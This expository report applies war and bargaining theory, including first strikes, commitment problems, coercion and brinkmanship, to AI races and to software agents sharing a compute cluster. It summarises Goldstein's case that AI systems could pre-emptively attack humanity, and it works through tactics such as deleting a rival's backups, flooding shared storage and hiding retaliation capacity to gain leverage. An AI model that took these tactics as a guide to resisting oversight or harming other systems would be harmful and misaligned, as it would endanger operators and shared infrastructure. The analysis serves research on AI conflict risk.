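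Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several seemingly different causes of war. One of these causes is the advantage of striking first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain his argument that an agent that holds back gives this advantage to its opponent, which is equivalent to a sudden loss of power. By this argument, pre-emptive and preventive attacks follow the same logic.

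Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that theories of this kind do not show how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. The objection has less force against removal attacks, since their purpose is to destroy the rival. But it implies that A's attack must actually destroy B to solve the problem. If A wins the first night's processors and B returns from a backup the next evening with its extra copies, A has suffered the losses of a fight and is in the same danger as before.

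### The first-strike threshold

In the five-night example the loser of a fight simply loses. A real victim may hit back before it goes down, or leave behind something that does. Let π be the chance that A disables B before B can retaliate, V what A gains if it succeeds, D the damage if B retaliates, and I the cost of striking. If waiting is worth 0 to A, it strikes when

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0,

which means that V must exceed

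V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses this threshold to describe a nuclear standoff. The threshold is a special case of the attacker's calculation given earlier, and it assumes that retaliation always follows a failed strike and never follows a successful one.

With I = 5 and D = 100, V* is 16.7 if π is 0.9, 110 if π is 0.5, and 950 if π is 0.1. The whole cluster is worth 500 units over five nights, so an agent with a 0.1 chance of a clean strike would have no reason to attack for it.

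Retaliation by an agent that has already been attacked is called a second strike, and the formula shows why it matters so much that the ability to retaliate survives. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of disabling B, and B can do 100 in damage if it survives, which puts the threshold at 16.7. If B doubles the damage it can do to 200, the threshold rises to 27.8. If B instead hides one more backup and so reduces A's chance to 0.8, the threshold rises to 31.3. If A is certain to disable B, the threshold is only 5, which is what A loses by striking, however much damage B could have done. An agent that fears removal may therefore do better to make its means of retaliation harder to find than to make them more destructive.

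Fear of B lowers A's threshold for striking. If A expects to lose 20 by waiting, because B is growing or about to strike, the numerator falls by 20. At π = 0.9, this makes the threshold negative, so A would strike even if its only benefit from removing B were avoiding that loss.

### Whether a race to AGI has a second strike

Tan sets up the nuclear threshold to contrast it with a race between two states or companies to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks. Deploying an AGI is not in itself an attack, but in the model it can do the work of one. With probability π the system does what its owner intends, and the first side to deploy takes almost the whole prize V. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs both sides D. If the loser's share of the prize is zero, the payoffs are:

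- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π. With I = 5 and π = 0.1, this threshold is 50, whatever the size of D. At V = 100 and D = 100, deploying first is worth −85 and coming second −90, so each side rushes to deploy a system it expects to be harmed by. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region".

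A side that believes its rival is more careless has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.9 and the rival's with probability 0.85, then with D = 100 and I = 5 the threshold falls to zero. A larger catastrophe would lower it further.

Tan concludes that an AGI race, unlike a nuclear standoff, has no credible second strike. The side that comes second is too weak to retaliate if the winner's AGI works, and holding back does not protect it if that AGI fails.

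The first half of that claim assumes that AGI would make the winner dominant in every domain. Tan cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work for this assumption and offers no independent evidence. The model represents this dominance by setting the loser's share of the prize near zero, but a loser with a small share could still retaliate. A country could lose every market for AI and still have nuclear missiles on submarines. Suppose that the loser has a 0.5 chance of retaliating and that retaliation would reduce the winner's payoff by 100. That loss falls on the winner alone, so it does not cancel, and the threshold at π = 0.1 doubles from 50 to 100. Tan's proposal to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage relies on the same principle. To prevent a second strike, an AGI would have to find and disable the loser's weapons before the loser used them. The likelihood of that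 depends on the size of the winner's lead and on how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military one, and the model includes neither factor.

The cancellation itself depends on a different assumption, that if one side waits the other will deploy anyway. Let f be the probability that it does, and suppose that both sides get 0 if neither deploys. The threshold becomes

(I + (1 − f)(1 − π)D)/π.

With the same numbers as before and no retaliation, the threshold is 50 when f is 1, 140 when f is 0.9, 500 when f is 0.5, and 950, the ordinary first-strike threshold, when f is 0. Even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan limits the argument to a race already under way, and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm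 from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The model also leaves out what the trailing side might do before anyone deploys. If defeat really would leave it with nothing, it has the strongest possible motive to launch a preventive attack on the leader's data centres while it still has the means. Tan's assumption would then rule out retaliation after deployment but make an attack before deployment more likely.

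### The commitment problem in the laboratory

Fearon worked out when a declining side should fight in a game that may last many rounds. In each round the two sides can divide a prize worth 1, and another round follows with probability d. The rising side wins a fight with probability r₁ in the first round and r₂ in later rounds, and fighting reduces the declining side's payoff by c.

- If the declining side fights at once, it can expect (1 − r₁)/(1 − d) − c, since the game lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average.
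- If it settles, it can at best get the whole first prize. After that, with probability d, it gets what a fight in the second round would be worth to it, which is (1 − r₂)/(1 − d) − c. The rising side has no reason to offer more.

Fighting is better when

d·r₂ − r₁ > c(1 − d)².

A higher d makes the left-hand side larger and the right-hand side smaller, so the declining side, which fears the future, is more likely to fight the longer it expects to live with its rival. This is the opposite of the familiar result in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a long future helps cooperation because each player can punish the other later.

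In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley reported a test of this prediction on 72 students, whom computers paired anonymously. In each pair, a proposer offered a share of the prize to a responder, who could accept or reject it. Rejection cost each student 0.2 and triggered a lottery whose winner took the whole prize in that round and all later ones. Both students knew that the proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second. The probability of another round was 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the rest. By Fearon's condition, responders with the 0.7 probability should have rejected every first offer, and those with the 0.3 probability should have accepted an offer of 0.73.

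The students played two series, each against every possible partner. In the second, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short, a modest difference that just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The difference was small partly because proposers facing a short future offered too little, 0.63 on average, and responders rejected many of these offers. Among offers of 0.7 or more, the gap was much clearer, with rejection rates of 61 per cent when the future was long and 35 per cent when it was short. In the first series, the overall rates were almost equal, which suggests that the students needed practice to see the incentive.

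The experiment supports the theory's direction better than its exact predictions, since responders accepted more than a third of the offers they should always have refused and refused about a third of those they should have accepted. It also leaves out much of the uncertainty in real conflicts, because the students knew the odds, the costs and the size of the coming shift, and could not bluff about their strength. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) used a different model and also found that subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

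### AI and humanity as the two sides

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein treats humanity as the declining side. He considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, that can reason strategically and that are about as powerful as people. Drawing on AI research, he argues that such systems are likely to grow stronger, because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. Humanity could not trust them to keep today's bargain once they were stronger, so it would have a motive to attack first. The AI systems, foreseeing this, would have a motive to attack before humanity did. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon on why gradual shifts in power may allow a settlement, and considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous shifts.

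Some of the bargains people would most like to make with such systems would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch makes an AI system weaker, while winning a limited right to improve itself makes it stronger and able to use that strength to reopen the deal. Goldstein compares these bargains to the 1967 dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would also have had the advantage in any later fight. A dispute over administrator rights on the cluster would be similar, whereas gaining or losing ten processors might not affect who would win.

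He also thinks that a war between AI and humanity could be hard to limit. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both try to incapacitate the other completely. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint therefore makes sense only for a side that expects it in return. Human enemies have formed such expectations around what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. An AI system may have no territory, cities or civilians that a matching rule could cover. A fight that began over concessions might then become one in which each side tries to remove the other.

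The argument applies a theory of war between states to a conflict that has never happened, so its strength depends on how similar the two cases are. Goldstein's evidence for a coming shift in power is partly that language models get better at their training task, and he acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert test scores into a chance of victory. The direction of the shift is easier to defend than its size or speed, but whether A attacked in the five-night example depended on the size and speed. The model also stops being useful if one side becomes vastly stronger. Goldstein notes that people who step on anthills have no need to bargain with the ants, because they lose almost nothing by fighting.

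A declining state usually cannot stop its rival's economy from growing, but people build AI systems and could build them more slowly. This difference favours peace, so Goldstein proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities. A cap would be difficult to maintain because developers compete with one another, and each would need to trust that the others were keeping to it.

### Agents that learned to remove each other

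Simple learning agents have learned to remove rivals without being told to. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, built at the AI company DeepMind. Two agents moved around a grid and received a reward of 1 for each apple they collected. Each apple grew back after a set time. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits took its rival out of the game for a fixed number of steps. Hitting a rival brought no reward, so an agent benefited only by having the apples to itself while the rival was gone.

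Each agent learned by trial and error over 40 million steps, using a small neural network that estimated the future reward from each action. The researchers varied how quickly apples returned and how long a hit agent stayed away, and measured how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. The reason for the second result may be that longer removal gives an agent that hits first more time safe from its rival. Longer removal also makes being hit worse, which could in principle have made the agents more cautious.

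When the researchers matched aggressive and peaceful agents against each other, the payoffs usually formed a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent did well against a peaceful one. Two aggressive agents kept knocking each other out, which gave each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, which is consistent with firing to remove a rival, since firing takes time away from collecting apples and the benefit comes only after the rival has gone. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain from a rival's absence.

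Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, and the larger networks could learn it. In a second game, Wolfpack, where two agents earned more by catching prey together, cooperation was the harder skill and larger networks cooperated more, so the first result does not show that more capable agents are more aggressive in general. Giving agents a larger store of past experience made them less aggressive in Gathering. The researchers attribute this to the extra experience helping agents more in dodging the beam than in aiming it, which is deterrence by denial or something close to it.

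The Gathering agents treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about each other, and neither could announce a threat or make a promise. The results are therefore evidence about what an agent gains by removing a rival, but they reveal little about whether a threat of retaliation would have restrained the agents. Researchers still use the game. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' strategies, and two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, the time an apple takes to grow back.

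## Attacks meant to gain bargaining leverage

An attacker benefits from a leverage attack only if the rival then does what the attacker wants, so the attack must leave the rival able to do it. Schelling illustrated this with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The mate laughs because a man with a cut throat can't tell them anything, and the captive knows it, so the captain puts the knife away. On the cluster, B would make the same mistake if it revoked A's login credentials to make A release 20 processors, because A needs those credentials to release them.

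The rival must be able to meet the demand as well as understand it. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965 to weaken the Vietcong, Schelling thought that Washington might not know how much control the North had over the Vietcong, and that the North might not know either. A demand can also fail because it allows too little time. If A needs an hour to save its work before it can release processors, it cannot meet a ten-minute deadline.

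To gain leverage over A, B must be able to stop the harm it causes. B can suspend A's programs and resume them once A complies, but if it deletes them, it can only offer to spare whatever remains. If A has nothing left to lose, it has no reason to concede. A dependent partner is a more promising target, as in the simulated coercion of a weaker ally described later.

### How damage changes the split

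The bargaining range contains many divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. To see what an attack can gain, we need a rule that picks one of them, and the mathematician John Nash proposed one in 1950. Let d_A and d_B be the disagreement payoffs, which are what each agent gets if bargaining fails. If A receives x of the 100 processors, it gains x − d_A by agreeing and B gains 100 − x − d_B. Under Nash's rule, x is the share that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

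(x − d_A)(100 − x − d_B)

The two factors always add up to 100 − d_A − d_B, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting x − d_A = 100 − x − d_B gives

x = 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2.

Each agent therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the two save by agreeing. In the earlier example, where fighting was worth 65 to A and 15 to B, A gets 75 processors.

Now suppose both disagreement payoffs are 30, so the split is 50 to 50. A uses 5 processors' worth of work to delete backups that B would need if bargaining failed, which lowers d_B to 10. The split becomes 60 to 40, and A ends with 55 after subtracting the 5 it used, a net gain of 5. The 5 does not affect the split because A has lost it whether or not the agents agree. But if B retaliates and lowers d_A by 12, A's share falls to 54. A then ends with 49, one less than if it had left B alone.

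In general, let Δ_B be the damage to B's disagreement payoff, Δ_A the damage B does to A's in return, and c the cost of the attack. A gains if

Δ_B − Δ_A > 2c.

The 2 is there because only half of any change in the disagreement payoffs reaches A's share. Stronger defences raise c and stronger retaliation raises Δ_A, as the next section explains.

An attacker seeking leverage should damage what its rival would fall back on and spare what they are bargaining over. Suppose A's attack on the backups also broke 10 of the processors the agents were dividing. The remaining 90 would split 55 to 35, and A would end with 50, no better off than before.

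If B can make the same attack, the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. When both attack, both disagreement payoffs fall to 10, the split returns to 50 to 50, and each agent ends with 45. An agent that attacks gets 55 instead of 50 if its rival doesn't attack, and 45 instead of 40 if its rival does, so attacking is better in either case. Yet both would be better off if neither attacked, because together they waste 10 processors' worth of work fighting over the terms of an agreement they both expect to reach.

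Nash's rule assumes that the agents know each other's disagreement payoffs and bargain equally well. If B is the tougher bargainer and keeps 80 per cent of the gain from agreeing, lowering d_B by 20 raises A's share by only 4, which is less than the payoff A gives up to attack. The rule also assumes that the agents always reach an agreement. If the attack makes B break off talks, A ends with 25, its disagreement payoff minus what it gave up to attack. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below one in six.

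A would do even better with a believable threat to delete the backups if bargaining failed. B's disagreement payoff would then be 10 without A deleting anything, and A would receive 60 with nothing deducted. But if bargaining did fail, A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and might gain nothing, so B has reason to doubt that A would do it. Deleting the backups before bargaining removes that doubt. An agent that can commit itself to carrying out its threats therefore has less need to attack for leverage.

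### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

Political scientists usually think it harder to make a rival give something up (compellence) than to keep it from acting (deterrence). *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force, and lists four explanations for the difficulty. Thomas Schelling described the burden of moving first. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, while giving in to a deterrent threat does not. Robert Art pointed to the humiliation of giving way. Finally, people's aversion to losses may make them resist harder when someone demands what they already have.

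The first two explanations apply to any agent that plans ahead. The other two may not apply to a program that maximises a numerical score, since it has no honour to defend and may weigh losses and gains equally. But language models learn from human writing, so they might imitate human reactions to a threat.

Further demands could come from onlookers as well as from the original coercer. If A gives up 20 processors to B, a third agent that reads the logs learns that threatening A works. Schelling observed that complying with a compellent threat, one that demands action, is conspicuous. The Soviet Union could not claim in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway, whereas China never had to admit that American threats had kept it from taking the island of Quemoy. He therefore saw some advantage in private or slightly vague demands, which are less embarrassing to meet.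 But the target is also more likely to misunderstand a vague demand.

History is a poor guide to how much harder compellence is than deterrence, because a successful deterrent threat may leave no event to count. Recorded failures of compellence can also mislead. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that the debate over such threats has neglected strategic selection. A state that would give in to a nuclear threat may avoid the crisis altogether, so the observed threats may fall mainly on states that expected them and had already decided to resist. A low success rate among those threats would then understate the weapons' influence.

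### Believing that the harm will stop

Suppose A will lose 20 processors' worth of work by morning if B keeps interfering, and B offers to stop if A hands over 10 processors. Let s be A's estimate of the probability that B would keep its word. If A refuses, it loses 20. If it concedes, it loses 10, plus another 20 if B continues anyway, for an average loss of 10 + (1 − s) × 20. A should therefore concede only if s is above 1/2.

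More generally, s multiplied by the harm must exceed the value of the concession. B can make up for some distrust by threatening more harm, but no threat is large enough if A is sure that the harm will continue whatever it does. A record of ruthlessness can therefore hurt a coercer, because it makes the promise to stop less believable even as it makes the threat more so.

Schelling noted that when compliance takes time, the coercer may need a pledge or a hostage to make the target keep its word after the pressure ends. Software agents could use a similar device to make the coercer keep its promise. For example, A could release one processor at a time, so that B would lose the remaining processors if it interfered again. Or A could place all 10 with the cluster's scheduler, which would return them to A if B stopped another of A's programs before morning.

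A coercer can also apply pressure too slowly to provoke a fight. Schelling wrote that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force because cutting off the water and electricity works just as well, if more slowly. In June 1945, French forces were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until they withdrew, which persuaded him to withdraw them. On the cluster, B could slow A's access to shared storage. No single delay would justify retaliation that also hurt A, and B could blame the delays on ordinary traffic. But A might believe that explanation and never realise that B wanted something.

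### Showing strength and resolve

An attack can bring concessions without doing any damage if it shows that the attacker is stronger than its rival thought. Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 units, and B believes each would get 30 if bargaining failed, but A would actually get 50. B will agree to an even split. If an attack showed B the truth, A would receive 60 under the Nash bargaining solution.

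A's word alone would not convince B that A is strong, so A breaks into one of B's programs and leaves without changing anything. Suppose a strong agent loses 4 by breaking in, a weak one loses 12, and either would gain 10 if B believed it was strong. Only a strong agent then has reason to break in, so B can infer that A is strong and concede the extra 10, leaving A with a net gain of 6. If either kind of agent lost only 4, a weak agent would break in too, and B would learn nothing about A's strength. The method also fails if demonstrating an advantage uses it up, as with the administrator password, which B would have lost by using it.

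An agent's resolve, meaning how much it would give up to get its way, can be private too. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) studies a defender whose resolve the challenger cannot see. A resolute defender can reveal itself by spending more on its forces than the disputed prize would be worth to an irresolute one. The challenger then does not attack. Under other conditions, an irresolute defender can afford to build the same forces as a resolute one, and its bluff works.

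In an earlier model by Powell, the defender signals resolve by raising the risk of nuclear war. Raising that risk harms the defender only if fighting breaks out. If fighting never broke out, an irresolute defender could send the same signal without consequence, so the signal is informative only if some crises end in war. By this reasoning, an agent that wants to show resolve without a fight should use up resources on its defences beforehand.

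### Raising a shared risk

Brinkmanship means raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants so that the other side will give way. Suppose agents A and B hold 50 processors each, and a crash of their shared storage would destroy both agents' work. A threat to crash it deliberately would be hard to believe, because A would lose everything too. Instead, A floods the storage with requests, creating a 0.25 chance of a crash by morning, and offers to stop at once if B gives up 10 processors. B does better to concede if the risk is above 0.2. At 0.25, it can expect 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 processors if it refuses, compared with the 40 it keeps if it concedes.

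A also takes a risk. It gets 60 if B concedes, but can expect only 37.5 if B refuses and A keeps up the flood. Attacking is therefore better for A than leaving B alone only if the probability that B will concede is above 5/9. B can protect itself by making a crash less harmful. If 40 of its 50 processors' worth of work is backed up, B would lose only 10 in a crash, so it would not give up 10 processors unless a crash were otherwise certain.

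Schram's main subject is a risk of this kind, the danger that a conventional war between nuclear powers will escalate by accident. In the model, a defender chooses how heavily to arm, which sets its probability p of winning a conventional fight. A challenger then decides whether to try to take a prize, and the defender decides whether to resist. If they fight, the fight ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)) and in disaster at the rate n, where α is a constant. The probability that it ends in disaster is

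n/(n + α/(p(1 − p))).

The risk of disaster is highest when the sides are evenly matched, because such fights last longest. With α = 0.25 and n = 0.1 per hour, an even fight lasts 55 minutes on average and has a 9 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the defender's chance of winning is 0.9, the figures are 21 minutes and 3.5 per cent.

In this model, deterrence requires that the defender be willing to fight and the challenger be unwilling. Each side values the prize at v, loses c per hour of fighting, and loses N if a disaster occurs.

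- The challenger stays out if p is at least αv/(c + nN).
- The defender is willing to fight if p is at least 1 − αv/(c + nN).

A higher n lowers the first threshold and raises the second, so the same risk that frightens the challenger also frightens the defender. Which effect matters depends on the prize. With c = 30 and N = 100, the defender needs the following chance of winning to deter the challenger:

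| Value of the prize to each side | No risk of disaster | Risk of 0.1 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

When the prize is worth 100, the defender is willing to fight despite the shared risk, which helps it keep the challenger out. When the prize is worth 40, the risk makes the defender reluctant to fight. A defender with a 0.7 chance of winning would then resist if there were no risk of disaster, but give way if the risk were 0.1 per hour. A challenger that could make the cluster more fragile might therefore win the smaller prize without a fight. Schram considers a defender that can set the risk, but not a challenger that can. This defender raises the risk when it needs to deter the challenger and lowers it when its own willingness to fight is in doubt.

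A higher risk of disaster makes war less common in the model, but it can lead a defender to use more force so that any fight ends quickly. Schram sees this logic in the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when 30,000 troops surrounded Budapest and crushed the uprising in eight days. When his son asked why the Americans had not intervened, Khrushchev replied that they possibly had no time. Schram acknowledges that there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly, so the case illustrates the model but does not test it. The model ties the danger to how long a fight lasts and leaves out the danger of a large first blow, which could matter more for software because a fight might be over in seconds.

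### Chicken and learning to yield

When two sides both refuse to back down from a shared danger, they are playing Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B yields | B presses |
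|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A presses | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

An agent's best choice depends on what its rival does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. It does best to press if the rival yields and to yield if the rival presses. This creates two stable outcomes, each with one agent pressing and the other yielding, and the agents disagree about which is better.

Two learning agents can fall into one of these outcomes by accident. If an agent's rival presses with probability q, the agent expects 5 − 15q from pressing and −2q from yielding, so pressing is better only when q is below 5/13, or about 0.38. Suppose A starts by pressing half the time. B then loses an average of 2.5 when it presses and 1 when it yields, so it learns to yield more often. Once B presses only a fifth of the time, A expects 2 from pressing and −0.4 from yielding, so it learns to press more. Eventually A always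 presses and B always yields. B would gain if A backed down, but each time B presses to make that happen, it loses 10 instead of 2.

Rachum and colleagues tested whether this happens in groups. They trained 300 populations of six agents, each with its own neural network. In every episode, the agents formed random pairs and played one round of Chicken, knowing only their opponent's ID number. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of pressing was more than 55 percentage points higher when the two met. Every population settled into a hierarchy. Across the 300 populations there were 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. The agents started with equal abilities, so a high rank did not reflect greater underlying strength.

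In 231 of the 248 hierarchies, the six agents ranked in a single line from most to least dominant. The other 17 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. If dominance in each pair had been independent of the other pairs and equally likely to go either way, about 2 per cent of hierarchies would have formed a line (720 of 32,768 possible outcomes). An agent that learned to press one opponent therefore probably became more likely to press others too.

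Agents had to recognise their opponents to learn which to yield to and which to press. When the researchers replaced more of the identifying numbers with random ones, the two agents in a pair pressed at more similar rates.

The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. The researchers placed experienced agents among untrained newcomers, each of which took the number of the agent it replaced. The experienced agents went on treating each number as they had before, pressing some newcomers and yielding to others. With only two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80 per cent of the relationships among the newcomers matched the old hierarchy, compared with about half expected by chance. An agent that takes over another's name on a shared system might likewise take over its standing.

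Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with hens and mice. Among both the mice and the agents, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked individuals were the least likely to be part of a cycle. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice.

The agents could not make threats, offer terms or remember a particular round, so the experiment covers learned yielding rather than deliberate coercion. The researchers used only one learning algorithm. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, the hierarchies were unstable, with agents holding one rank for some time and then moving to another.

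## How a stronger rival changes the incentive to attack

A rival may be stronger because it has better defences, more power to retaliate, more power to strike first, or good prospects for growth. Some of these strengths discourage an attack and others encourage one, and the effect can depend on whether the attacker wants to remove its rival or win concessions from it.

### Strong tonight or strong tomorrow

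In the earlier five-night example, A and B share 100 processors, and a fight on the first night reduces each agent's payoff by 20 processor-nights. When they are equally strong, A can expect 230 from fighting and 250 from an even split. If B is already twice as strong, A's chance of winning drops to 1/3 under the ratio rule, and A can expect 500/3 − 20 = 146.7 from fighting. If the agents share the savings from not fighting equally, A gets 166.7 from a settlement. Both figures are 83.3 lower than when the agents were equally strong, so attacking would still leave A 20 worse off than settling, and A accepts the smaller share.

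Suppose that staff will also make B four times as strong as A from the second night. A can then expect about 80 from the later nights, so B must offer it at least 66.7 of the cluster's 100 processors on the first night to prevent an attack. When the agents started out equal, the same growth would have required an offer of 150, which is more than the cluster has. B ends up equally strong in both cases, but A has less reason to attack when B is already stronger, because A's chance of winning then falls only from 1/3 to 1/5, rather than from 1/2 to 1/5. With these numbers, A has reason to attack only if B is currently less than one and a half times as strong as A.

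### Defence and retaliation

Better defences discourage both kinds of attack. A removal attack is worthwhile only if its prize exceeds the first-strike threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disabling the rival before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the resources used in the strike. With I = 5 and D = 100, defences that reduce π from 0.9 to 0.7 raise the threshold from 16.7 to 50. In the bargaining example, A used 5 processors' worth of work to lower B's disagreement payoff by 20. This raised A's share by 10, for a net gain of 5. If B's defences limit the damage to 8, A's share rises by only 4 and the attack leaves A worse off by 1.

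The ability to retaliate also discourages both, but it usually matters much more to an agent seeking leverage. If B responds to the attack on its backups by lowering A's disagreement payoff by 20, the split returns to 50 to 50, and A ends with 45 instead of the 50 it would have had without attacking.

The difference arises because the victim of a leverage attack survives to retaliate, whereas a successful removal attack prevents retaliation. With I = 5 and π = 0.9, doubling the damage D from 100 to 200 raises the gain needed to justify a removal attack from 16.7 to 27.8. For a leverage attack that is certain to bring retaliation, the concession must be worth more than I + D, so the gain needed rises from 105 to 205.

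The contrast weakens if removing B does not end the danger. B may have copies on other machines, or allies with their own reasons to punish A. If A still faces a 0.5 chance of retaliation after it disables B, the removal threshold is 66.7 when D is 100 and 127.8 when D is 200, so retaliation becomes a serious deterrent.

The contrast also weakens if B is unlikely to retaliate against a leverage attack. B may prefer to concede, since fighting back could wreck a settlement it still wants. If A puts the chance of retaliation at 0.1, doubling D raises the required gain from 15 to 25, about the same as for removal.

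### First strikes and growth

If B could win by striking first, A has a reason to strike before B does. Suppose A thinks there is a 0.25 chance that B will attack, and that A would lose 50 if the attack succeeded. A's expected loss from waiting is 2.5 if B's attack would succeed with probability 0.2, and 10 if it would succeed with probability 0.8. Subtracting these losses from the numerator of the threshold, with I = 5, π = 0.9 and D = 100 as before, gives a threshold of 13.9 in the first case and 5.6 in the second. A is therefore more willing to attack when B is stronger, even though B is equally likely to attack in both cases.

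The same power makes a leverage attack more dangerous for A, because B may mistake a limited attack for the start of an attempt to remove it. In the bargaining example, A ends with 55 if the attack works as planned. If B responds by removing A, A gets nothing and has still used up 5. A one-in-twelve chance of that response is enough to make the attack no better than peace.

B's expected growth gives A a reason to press its demands early. If from tomorrow an upgrade will limit the damage A can do to B, tonight may be A's last chance to use that threat. But the attack still gains only 5 tonight, and any concession about later nights is a promise that a stronger B will have reason to break. Removing B secures the later nights as well. Leverage could also secure them if the concession limited B's growth, for example by making B give up some of its new copies. Such a demand might leave A with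 no reason for a preventive attack.

| If B has more… | A's incentive to remove B | A's incentive to attack B for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | Falls | Falls |
| Power to retaliate | Falls slightly, or sharply if copies or allies survive | Falls sharply if B is likely to retaliate |
| Power to strike first | Rises if A fears an attack | Falls if B might respond by removing A |
| Expected growth | Rises, most of all from parity | Rises for a time, but lasts only if the concession limits growth |

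### Attacking out of fear

A may attack B pre-emptively even if they have no dispute over processors. A may prefer peace to attacking a peaceful rival, but still attack because it thinks B is about to strike. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack, where any attack ends the peace for good. Let P be the value of lasting peace to one side, F its payoff if it attacks a peaceful rival, S its payoff if it stays peaceful and its rival attacks, and W its payoff if both attack at once. Attacking first is an advantage, so F > W > S.

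The predatory incentive, F − P, is what a side gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive incentive, W − S, is what it gains by attacking a rival that would have attacked anyway. This distinction is separate from whether the attack is meant to remove the rival or to gain leverage over it. A side may attack a peaceful rival to remove it or to win concessions, and F covers both. A side that attacks out of fear may choose removal as the safest way to prevent the attack it expects.

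The game that introduced equilibrium earlier in this report had P = 50, F = 45, W = 25 and S = 10, so the predatory incentive is −5 and the pre-emptive incentive is 15. Under complete information, when both sides know all the payoffs and know that the other knows them, peace is an equilibrium whenever F is no greater than P. W and S do not affect this, because neither side expects an attack.

Strategic risk changes this. Suppose the value of peace varies a little, and each agent has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

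- An agent whose estimate is low enough attacks whatever its rival does.
- An agent with a slightly higher estimate knows that its rival's may have been that low, and may attack to avoid being caught unprepared.
- The same reasoning then applies to agents with estimates slightly higher still.
- When the two sides are alike, the fear stops spreading only at the point where an agent would stay peaceful even if it thought its rival as likely to attack as not.

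Against such a rival, peace is worth (P + S)/2 and attacking (F + W)/2. Peace therefore survives only if

P > F + (W − S).

In the example, the right-hand side is 60, which is more than the 50 that peace is worth, so peace breaks down. A would stay peaceful only if it thought the chance of an attack was below 1/4.

This result holds even when both sides' estimates are almost perfect, because the two sides still lack common knowledge of the payoffs. Common knowledge means that each side knows the payoffs, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Two agents that read the same system logs with slightly different delays could also lack it. A public record would reduce the problem if both agents knew that they had both read it.

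### Why more weapons can make peace less stable

Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that if both sides gain weapons equally, the payoffs fall for attacking a peaceful rival (F), for fighting when both sides attack (W) and for being attacked by surprise (S). Under complete information, this always favours peace, because a lower F makes attacking a peaceful rival less tempting. Under strategic risk, weapons can make a surprise attack so much worse for the victim that peace becomes harder to sustain, which happens if S falls by more than F and W do together.

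The following invented payoffs show how this can happen when peace is worth 50:

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | Value peace must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Medium | 36 | 22 | 5 | 53 |
| Heavy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

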